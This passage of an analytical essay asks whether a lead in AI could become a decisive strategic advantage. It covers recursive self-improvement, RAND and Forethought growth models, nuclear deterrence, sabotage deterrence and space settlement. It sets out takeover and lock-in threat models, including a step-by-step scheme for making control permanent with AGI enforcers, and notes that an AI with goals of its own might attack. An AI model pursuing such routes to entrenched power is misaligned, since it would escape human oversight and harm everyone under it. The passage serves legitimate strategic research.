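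A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a follower six months behind trails by seven points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its models are noticeably worse, but they can do many of the same things.

If the leader's progress became ten times faster, perhaps because AI had taken over the research, the leader would gain 70 points in six months, which would take five years at today's rate. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, is about 48 points behind Fable 5.2. A follower still six months behind would therefore trail the leader by much more than GPT-4 trails today's best models.

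If followers also sped up tenfold, they might close the same seven points in about 18 days, and the leader would gain very little. But some ways of catching up would not speed up as much as research. AI could accelerate distillation and the search for cheaper training methods, while hiring a rival's researchers or getting more chips could still take months.

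## Whether a lead could become a decisive advantage

A lead of a few months would not by itself give anyone control of the world, even if AI progress became much faster. The leader would have to turn that lead into power its rivals could not resist. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a blog series on how that might happen, tightens Bostrom's definition into a practical test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so.

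A lead could become a decisive advantage in three main ways. The leader's AI could improve itself so fast that nobody catches up, the leader's economy could outgrow the rest of the world, or its armed forces and hackers could become strong enough to overpower even a country with nuclear weapons. Rapid self-improvement would help with the other two, so most accounts of domination begin with it.

### AI that improves AI

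*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done entirely by AI, which would run Good's loop at machine speed. According to the paper, most projections put superintelligence months to years after AI research is fully automated. The leader could then use the superintelligence for weapons, industry or politics.

According to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for RAND, better software currently has about the same effect as doubling the computing power behind AI every six months. The report cites an estimate that automated research might shorten that to one or two months. With a doubling every two months, a follower whose software stayed six months behind would have an eighth of the leader's effective computing power instead of half.

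Shortages of chips, diminishing returns or quick imitation by rivals could still keep the loop from producing a lasting lead.

The evidence from 2026 shows that AI is taking over more research, but not that anyone is widening their lead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Each task would have taken a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

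Doubling the share of completed tasks does not double the speed of research. Suppose these tasks made up all of AI research and agents did their share instantly. People would still have to do the other 54%, so research could go at most 1.9 times as fast as with no agents (1 / 0.54). In March the limit would have been 1.3 times. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to do 90% of the work. This calculation leaves out projects that become worth doing only because agents reduce the work they take, so the effect could be larger.

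Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He may have been using the term loosely, or things may have changed within weeks. The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements.

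A feedback loop that speeds up every leading company equally gives none of them a decisive advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use AI heavily in their research, and they still overtake one another quickly. That could change if one company fully automated its research well before the others.

### Domination without a sudden leap

Many people who doubt that one project could dominate the world expect AI to improve gradually and in many places at once. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that premise but argued that one project could still dominate. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

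He argued that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years before. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, so the great powers kept each other in check. But if progress were 10 times faster, a lead of three years might be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months might be.

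A company could perhaps build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because they depend on people and institutions that would not speed up as much. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors would support a leading company for years without asking it to sell its best technology. He put the chance that a single project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more, although he thought people with a well-controlled AI might choose not to.

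Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had overlooked that a lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a leader has 30 secret innovations and its follower makes ten a year, which puts the follower three years behind. If the follower starts making 100 a year, the same 30 innovations give a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 300 secret innovations to stay three years ahead.

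How much a lead matters depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates with its own engine, the distance between them grows while the time gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only a little and the time gap shrinks. The wind represents discoveries that everybody can use. A leader that produces only a tenth of its progress itself will probably lose its advantage, but Kokotajlo thinks a company doing 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably win.

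He also pointed out that such a company would not have to fight a national army. It might use AI-aided lobbying and activism to gain control of its own government, which already has an army.

### RAND's decisive economic advantage

In a report for RAND, Sytsma asks when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow by itself. He calls the second case a decisive economic advantage, in which the gap keeps widening and the follower has no feasible way to close it in time to matter. The advantage gives the leader the resources to dominate, but Sytsma does not claim that the leader would use them that way or that its position could never change.

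His model has two competing blocs and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap may shrink as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps can also feed each other, because using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, the lead grows when

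βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise change, and both are negative when the gaps shrink. If both are −0.2 a year, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are each 0.1, because their product of 0.01 is below 0.04, and grows if each is 0.3, because their product of 0.09 is above it. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma tries values across the whole range from 0 to 1.

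When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use more AI, learn from using it and earn still more. A chip shortage slows the leader at first, but the same shortage can later keep a poorer follower from competing.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. These are the results when investment responds quickly to new opportunities:

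| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes an extreme outcome more likely but hardly changes how often the lead fades. Even a three-month lead can grow into an enormous gap if the feedback is strong enough, but a two-year lead eventually disappears if the feedback is too weak.

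If two blocs start level, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to be 100 times richer after 20 years. It could then spend a tenth of its annual income on hardware, an amount equal to ten years of the follower's entire output. In the middle column, the leader ends up only about 30% richer on average.

About half of Sytsma's simulations reached a 100-fold gap, but this does not show that domination has an even chance of happening, because the result depends partly on the values he chose. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, assumed an intelligence explosion, in which a lead in technology tends to widen itself. Of these, 1,942 (nearly 80%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. Runs that assumed an explosion therefore made up 96% of the 100-fold cases. The upper limit of 0.50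 assumes that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software would survive copying by rivals. If rivals copied everything, the gap would not grow explosively.

The 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to develop when there was an intelligence explosion, and longer without one. Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of a policy to slow the leader's research and hardware supply prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier worked better. The model assumes that a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such a policy.

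It also leaves out war, alliances and loss of control of the AI, and its main version assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely. Even so, it makes clear that advocates of the winner-takes-all premise have to show that AI research will accelerate itself in a way that rivals cannot copy.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether economic growth alone could be enough.

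Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. AGI and robots could change this, because a country could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output and then more workers still. The growth rate would itself rise as the economy grew, so a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

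Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's initial size, t is time in years and k sets the pace. Suppose a leader starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%, the two do not trade or share technology, and k is 0.005. The leader begins by growing at 30% a year and the others at 20%. These rates are invented, but they show how the process works:

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
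|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output soon after that, which is impossible, so growth would have to level off. The leader dominates only if growth becomes extremely fast before then. Forethought thinks economies might eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* estimates that an economy that embraced AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to simpler tools. The estimate compares two policies, not two rival countries, but if two economies of equal size had growth rates that far apart, the faster one would take about 120 years to become 100 times larger than the other.

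Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to dominate. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the rest of the world traded freely, it would be the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. (A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight turns 1:3 into 8:3, or 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

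The hardest problem is keeping the technology from spreading. If the others could copy enough to grow as fast as the leader, the leader's share in the example would stay at 60%. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would then be German. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, even to friendly democracies. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread, but is unsure whether any country would. The most likely candidates are an American-led bloc that excludes authoritarian countries and a small group that has seized power in a coup.

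A single company would have a harder time. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and a trillion dollars' worth of factories and robots, against about $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which Forethought at first thought more likely, reaching that total would take nine years, and the company's monopoly on AI would almost certainly end first.

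Forethought also considers whether a country could use a temporary economic lead to claim the rest of the solar system's resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that succeeded could become far richer than any rival left behind. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of those resources, especially if others saw what was at stake. A moderate lead would turn into domination only if the first to arrive could keep nearly everything.

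### Weapons, hacking and nuclear deterrence

The military route requires the leader's AI to design better weapons or find flaws in its rivals' systems. The leader must then build the weapons, train its forces to use them and either defeat its rivals or frighten them into submitting. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be enough.

Hacking could be quicker, because it doesn't require building factories. But the victim of a cyberattack can often repair or replace its systems, and to stay in control, the attacker has to keep defeating those repairs. Anthropic used its 2026 lead in hacking mainly for defence, so nobody learned how much coercive power such a lead could provide.

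A decisive military advantage also has to overcome nuclear deterrence. No sensible government attacks a nuclear power that could survive a first strike and still destroy the attacker's cities. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists the requirements for deterrence: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons must survive, and retaliation must cause harm that the attacker cares about. AI would have to remove at least one of these conditions, for example by disabling the weapons or making missile defence reliable.

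Amodei doubts that deterrence would hold against a country with much more powerful AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think nuclear powers could probably protect their forces well enough to preserve a credible threat.

The attacker would need extraordinary reliability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three would survive. For a 90% chance of disabling them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97% per weapon. Exploiting a flaw in the command system could disable many weapons at once, which would make the task easier, but the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target.

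Amodei can be right to worry even if the winner-takes-all premise is wrong, partly because AI gives a defender reason to doubt the deterrence it relies on. The same uncertainty should make an attacker hesitate, since it needs to be confident that deterrence will fail. A reckless leader or an AI with goals of its own might attack anyway.

### The time it takes to build things

Software research can speed up far more than construction can. Sytsma's report gives planning figures of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a new chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A country with a six-month lead in AI could lose that lead before finishing either. Weapons also need materials, testing and production, however quickly an AI can design them.

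Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects these delays to spread the arrival of superintelligence over many steps. AI would become superhuman in some fields well before others, and discoveries would still need checking. He thinks one country would not gain the means to rule the rest at any single moment, partly because fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for intelligence alone to master.

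Mazarr is probably right about the first months after a breakthrough, because existing factories and armies would still limit what the leader could do. His argument is weaker over several years. Robots that could build more robots would ease the shortage of factories, and an AI that was superhuman in only a few fields might still dominate if those fields included weapons design and robotics. The leader would have to keep its advantage while it built all this, so how fast rivals could copy the technology matters as much as how fast the leader could build.

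### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals may sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this threat as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, others would sabotage its project, at first covertly and if necessary by physically damaging its data centres. Each state would know this in advance and so would not make the attempt.

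Katzke and Futerman treat such attacks as a danger of racing, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack as a system of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states should agree on what would provoke sabotage, above all fully automated AI research, and set up inspections. They also say that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals can no longer interfere with them.

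Critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A government might also fear nuclear retaliation for attacking a data centre more than it fears coming second in AI. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress and may start a war by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this progress would be harder for states to observe than the proposal assumes.

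Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They argue that deterrence can work despite some vagueness, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. Big data centres are hard to hide or bury, and most AI companies have poor security. Even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection.

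The critics are persuasive that MAIM would be a dangerous way to keep order for long. But sabotage could prevent a decisive advantage just by delaying the leader for as long as its lead, and with leads of around six months, a little sabotage may be enough. Stealing the leader's model could have the same effect without damaging anything. The leader could also sabotage a follower to stop it from catching up. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the American-Chinese race as a prisoner's dilemma and finds that both sides end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

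Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes its own systems harder to disable and keeps pace in AI. If this worked, neither side would need to strike first out of fear. But each would also be better able to finish its project, so the plan depends on his view that neither side will gain a sudden advantage.

### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do with its lead if it built AGI a year before China. American success would prove that AGI is possible, reveal something about how to build it, and persuade Beijing to treat it as a national emergency, so the United States would soon lose its lead if it did nothing with it.

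Gwern's suggestions for using the year are mostly alarming. The United States could launch a huge hacking campaign against Chinese AI projects, or seek United Nations approval for a ban on rival AGI and enforce it with air strikes. It could also share the technology with China, which might bring peace but would give up the lead. Gwern argues that asking the AGI for a better idea isn't a plan if Americans would refuse to carry out any idea that would work.

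Amodei and Aschenbrenner propose that the leader offer rivals a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules. But a rival that expects to catch up in a year has little reason to accept poor terms, unless the leader's advantage is clearly growing or the leader threatens to use force. If the leader offers better terms, it can rely less on threats, but it also gives up more control.

An international arrangement might be more acceptable. Kokotajlo suggested that a project with a well-controlled AI could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a joint project like CERN, with strong punishments for countries that broke away, would give its members a collective decisive advantage. Somebody would still have to enforce the ban or the punishments. Outgrowing the world is the main route that avoids direct coercion,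 and it takes longer than a year by every estimate above.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States faced a version of Gwern's question when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That four-year lead was much longer than any country's current lead in AI.

The United States did not use its atomic bombs to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the two sides could not agree on terms. The American monopoly did not prevent the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. Some Americans, including senior officers, favoured a preventive war. Gwern writes that the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of bombing Moscow at once could in theory have preserved American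 supremacy, but that it "was never going to happen".

The United States still refrained from nuclear attack after it lost its monopoly on the bomb, even though the Soviet Union at first lacked good means, in the 1950s, of delivering its bombs to the United States. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes President Eisenhower's objection to a nuclear war, that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

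The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is the best historical evidence that a country can be alone in having a terrifying weapon for years without gaining control of the world. It is less clear whether the United States was unwilling to kill millions of people or unable to win without unacceptable losses. If it was unwilling, a more ruthless government might have acted differently, whereas if it was unable, the case shows only that the bomb was not decisive. Both explanations have some truth. The United States had few bombs in the first years and depended on aircraft to deliver them, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response.

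AI could differ from the bomb in ways that make a monopoly more dangerous. AI might help its owner design better AI and so extend a lead, which the atomic bomb could not do for the United States. Bombs can destroy a country but not govern it, whereas AI might do the work of police and administrators. If AI made it possible to disarm an enemy with few deaths, Eisenhower's objection would be much weaker. But a company can use AI every day without attacking anyone, so rivals have many more chances to study and copy it than they had with the bomb.

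A government that expected permanent defeat if a rival built AGI would have a stronger motive to strike than American leaders had in the 1940s. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of AGI. Those who believed that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

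## Whether control of the future could be made permanent

A winner that had overpowered every rival would still have to keep what it had won. People who say that the first developer of superintelligence would "control the future" tend to run together three claims:

- The winner would control the Earth for decades.
- The winner would control the Earth permanently.
- The winner would control the lightcone, including settlements in galaxies billions of light years away.

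The difference matters because the stakes are astronomical only if the effects are permanent. Fifty years of tyranny would be a disaster for the billions of people who lived through it. But if humanity then recovered and expanded into space, it would have lost almost none of the reachable universe to the delay.

### What ended earlier regimes, and what AI could change

Every regime in history either has ended or is still young compared with the timescales in this argument. Rulers die, and Alexander the Great's empire broke up among his generals after his death in 323 BC. Successors can want something else, as in Spain, where Francisco Franco's chosen heir, the king, helped restore democracy. Subjects revolt, and they are most likely to win when soldiers change sides, as the Romanian army did in 1989. Foreign armies invade. Beliefs also change, even among rulers, and by the late 1980s many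 Soviet leaders no longer believed in their system enough to hold it together by force.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove all these causes. They think it would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Holden Karnofsky had already listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, calling his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

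In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill turns the argument of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman into something like a recipe. A ruler who wanted to fix a constitution for ever could:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Put that AGI in charge, or build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making disloyal ones.
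3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident could destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goals after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The table lists these and similar methods alongside what ended earlier regimes.

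| What ended earlier regimes | How AI could prevent it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | Digital minds do not age | The mind keeps its goals as it learns |
| Successors wanted something else | The stored original checks each successor | A cleverer successor cannot fool it |
| Soldiers refused orders and subjects revolted | AI enforcers do not defect | Nobody can tamper with all of them |
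| Foreign enemies invaded | The winner leaves no foreign power standing | It also stops new rivals from forming |
| Beliefs changed | The ruler designs the values of new minds | The designs work as intended |

Preserving an AGI's data is the easy part of making control permanent, because extra copies quickly make random errors rare. As an invented example, suppose that the AGI's stored weights take up ten trillion bits, that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of corrupting any given bit, and that a yearly check restores whatever the majority of copies agree on. With three copies, about 30 wrong bits a year would slip through. With eleven copies, at least six would have to fail on the same bit in the same year, and the chance of even one such error in a billion years would be less than one in a hundred billion. But extra copies protect only against independent accidents. Someone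 who could alter all eleven at once would get past the check, and a flaw in the original would be preserved along with everything else.

Applying the goals is much harder than storing them. A constitution written today would have to cover inventions and kinds of people that its drafters never imagined. An AGI would have to keep learning to govern such a world, and as it learned it might come to interpret the constitution differently. Reloading the original AGI would help only if it could judge successors far more capable than itself, and people face the same difficulty in overseeing superintelligence.

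Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's conclusion assumes that somebody knows how to align AGI reliably and that the institution starts with enough power to defend itself against any outside threat, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They address only what would be feasible and leave open whether anyone would choose it. Reliable alignment is still a long way off, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

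### From decades to millions of years

If one actor overpowered all others and kept control of its AI, it could probably hold the Earth for decades. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Both relied on human informers and faced foreign enemies. A ruler with AI police and no foreign enemies should find it easier to stay in power. The most likely threats would be the AI itself or a quarrel among the few people who shared command.

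A regime would need a far lower yearly risk of failure to last millions of years than to last decades. With a 0.2% chance of falling each year, it has a 90% chance of surviving for 50 years, a 13% chance of surviving for a thousand, and practically no chance of surviving for a million. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to average about one in ten million.

MacAskill thinks a regime could make its control permanent in stages. In his example, a world government is very likely to keep power for 10 years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen terms, each twice as long as the last, would add up to 1.3 million years. A regime with a 99% chance of surviving each term would have an 84% chance of surviving them all, but with a 90% chance per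 term, that falls to 17%. The idea therefore depends on the regime becoming more secure over time.

MacAskill gives several reasons to expect that control of the future could be made permanent. Once a civilisation had invented nearly everything it could, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes. He asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have copied his own mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. A later dictator might not even need surveillance, because people designed to support the regime would never rebel.

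A reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do*, a LessWrong post that summarises the essay, thinks that self-modification and the design of new beings would lead to instability rather than stability. The effect probably depends on who controls the technology. A society in which everyone could rewrite their own values might change faster than any has before, while one in which a single ruler decided what values everyone else could have might hardly change at all. So the technology would be more useful for maintaining tight control than for establishing it.

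MacAskill is more interested in whether values persist than in whether a particular ruler does. The people in power might always be able to change course but never want to. He also thinks an early event could shape the distant future without fixing it in place. For example, if the United States became dominant instead of China, the world might still be on a different path centuries later, even if the American system of government had changed completely by then. This weaker idea, which he calls persistent path-dependence, is easier to defend than permanent rule, but it means the winner would only influence the distant future, not decide it.

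MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how valuable the future will be, mostly through something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Permanent control of the Earth has a plausible mechanism and breaks no known law of nature, but the evidence for it is all theoretical, and nobody has kept a learning system's goals fixed for even a century.

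### Six hours of sunlight

To control the lightcone, the winner must also reach the galaxies in it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show that the ease of doing this makes it strange that no aliens have visited us.

The plan begins with an automated mine on Mercury, powered by one square kilometre of solar panels. The mine throws material into orbit around the Sun, where factories turn it into mirrors and solar collectors. These beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Each batch of collectors takes five years to build and place, but the growth is exponential, so the whole planet is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. By then the collectors form a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud around the Sun.

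The swarm powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes straight at their target galaxies. A probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself, along with a rocket for slowing down at the other end. When the machine arrives, it builds another swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy. These are the figures for three kinds of rocket:

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes | Launch energy | Time to collect it | Time if the machine weighs 500 tons |
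|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The title comes from the fusion row. Each of the 1.5 billion 15-ton probes has about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy at 80% of the speed of light. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the swarm turns a third of that into useful power and the guns lose half of it, the remaining 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts are enough to launch all the probes in six hours. The largest number of galaxies is well below Ord's 20 billion, partly because the probes are slower than light and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

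"Eternity in Six Hours" describes its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so the plan is to send 40 to each galaxy. If there were ten times as much of the larger dust, it would be hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. The fission rocket needs 31 tons of starting mass to stop a 30-gram payload, and by the rocket equation, exhaust that was 10% slower would raise that more than fourfold. The 30-gram machine doesn't exist yet, and the paper's nearest natural comparison is an acorn. But even with a 500-ton machine, the launches would take only thousands of years, which is very little on a cosmic scale. As far as anyone knows, physics would allow a winner to start settling the lightcone.

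### Whether the first to launch could keep others out

A faster probe can overtake one that launched earlier. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. A fusion probe at 80% of the speed of light would take about 3.1 million years to get there, and an antimatter probe at 99% would take about 2.5 million. A rival could therefore launch the antimatter probe almost 600,000 years later and still arrive first. Launching first gives little advantage unless the leader already has the fastest possible probes or can stop everyone else from launching.

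A government that ruled the whole Earth could prevent escape by forbidding launches. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that preventing escape gets harder once people live around several stars, because fugitives travelling at nearly the speed of light might be impossible to catch. They suggest that a ruling group worried about this would send "police probes" to most of the universe before anyone could escape, even if it had no other use for those galaxies.

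If nobody ruled the Earth, the contest might move to the Sun's energy. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates about a 70% chance that competition on Earth will settle the long-term future and a 30% chance that competition for a Dyson swarm will, leaving almost no chance for the race between the stars. A small lead in building the swarm might be enough because the swarm would grow exponentially. Four years after a first mover's collectors start reproducing, a rival would need about 80 times the original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million.

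One commenter replied that competitors with the same technology would see this coming and would not wait a year to start, let alone four. Another thought the technology was so far from existing that nobody could build it discreetly. Both objections are strong against a secret project by a company or country that is otherwise level with its rivals. They are weaker if only one side has superintelligence, though that side has probably already won on Earth.

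A leader in space might also try to trap everyone else on Earth by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that this would be difficult. A departing rocket spends only about eight minutes in the crowded zone, so its current chance of a fatal collision is about one in two million. If that zone became 500,000 times more dangerous, 78% of launches would still get through. Around a million tons of debris in the most harmful sizes could stop ordinary rockets, but engineers could add shielding, and the smaller pieces would soon fall out of orbit. However, Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* says that a powerful first mover might find better methods. For example, armed forces have probably already studied how to hit missiles during launch.

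International law offers little protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from claiming sovereignty over celestial bodies, but according to the Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City*, the treaty does not address private property. The institute campaigns for laws that would let permanent settlements claim the land around them, so it has an interest in finding a gap. But governments already act as if some private use is allowed. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* notes that American law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement on space exploration, permit asteroid mining, and that every step in building a Dyson swarm has a legal precedent.

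After one actor had won, nobody would be left to enforce the treaty against it, but the treaty could still matter before then because it gives governments an agreed reason to object to a land grab. MacAskill thinks the method of allocating star systems could decide who holds power indefinitely. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

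### Ruling a place that takes millions of years to answer

A message to Andromeda and back takes five million years, so no ruler could govern even a neighbouring galaxy by giving orders. Control there, as in the most distant settlements, would depend on whether the values built into the probes stayed the same.

The economist Robin Hanson had predicted that colonists who moved in short hops from star to star would evolve towards grabbing resources as fast as possible, because the fastest would leave the most descendants. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan leaves far less opportunity for that kind of evolution because it uses direct launches, with at most two or three generations of machines between the Sun and almost any star. But a settlement would then exist for billions of years, and it could change in that time without further copying.

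If each of 4.1 billion settled galaxies had a one-in-a-million chance of ever abandoning the winner's goals, about 4,100 would do so. If those galaxies kept to themselves, the winner's goals would still govern 99.9999% of the total, but if one of them could wreck the others, the winner might lose nearly everything. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, gives the example of vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and change the laws of physics, though nobody knows whether it is possible. With enough independent settlements, he argues, somebody would eventually set off a catastrophe like this, so a very effective system of government has to come before expansion.

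Ordinary war between galaxies looks much less worrying. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has explained an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who finds that defenders have the advantage. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers powered by a whole galaxy could blow up an Earth-sized planet in about a thousandth of a second, with no warning. But the attacker in Andromeda would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the light would take as long again to arrive, so anything that moved unpredictably would be safe.
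- Projectiles at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards their targets. A defender who saw the launch would have about 250,000 years to prepare, and would only have to nudge them off course.
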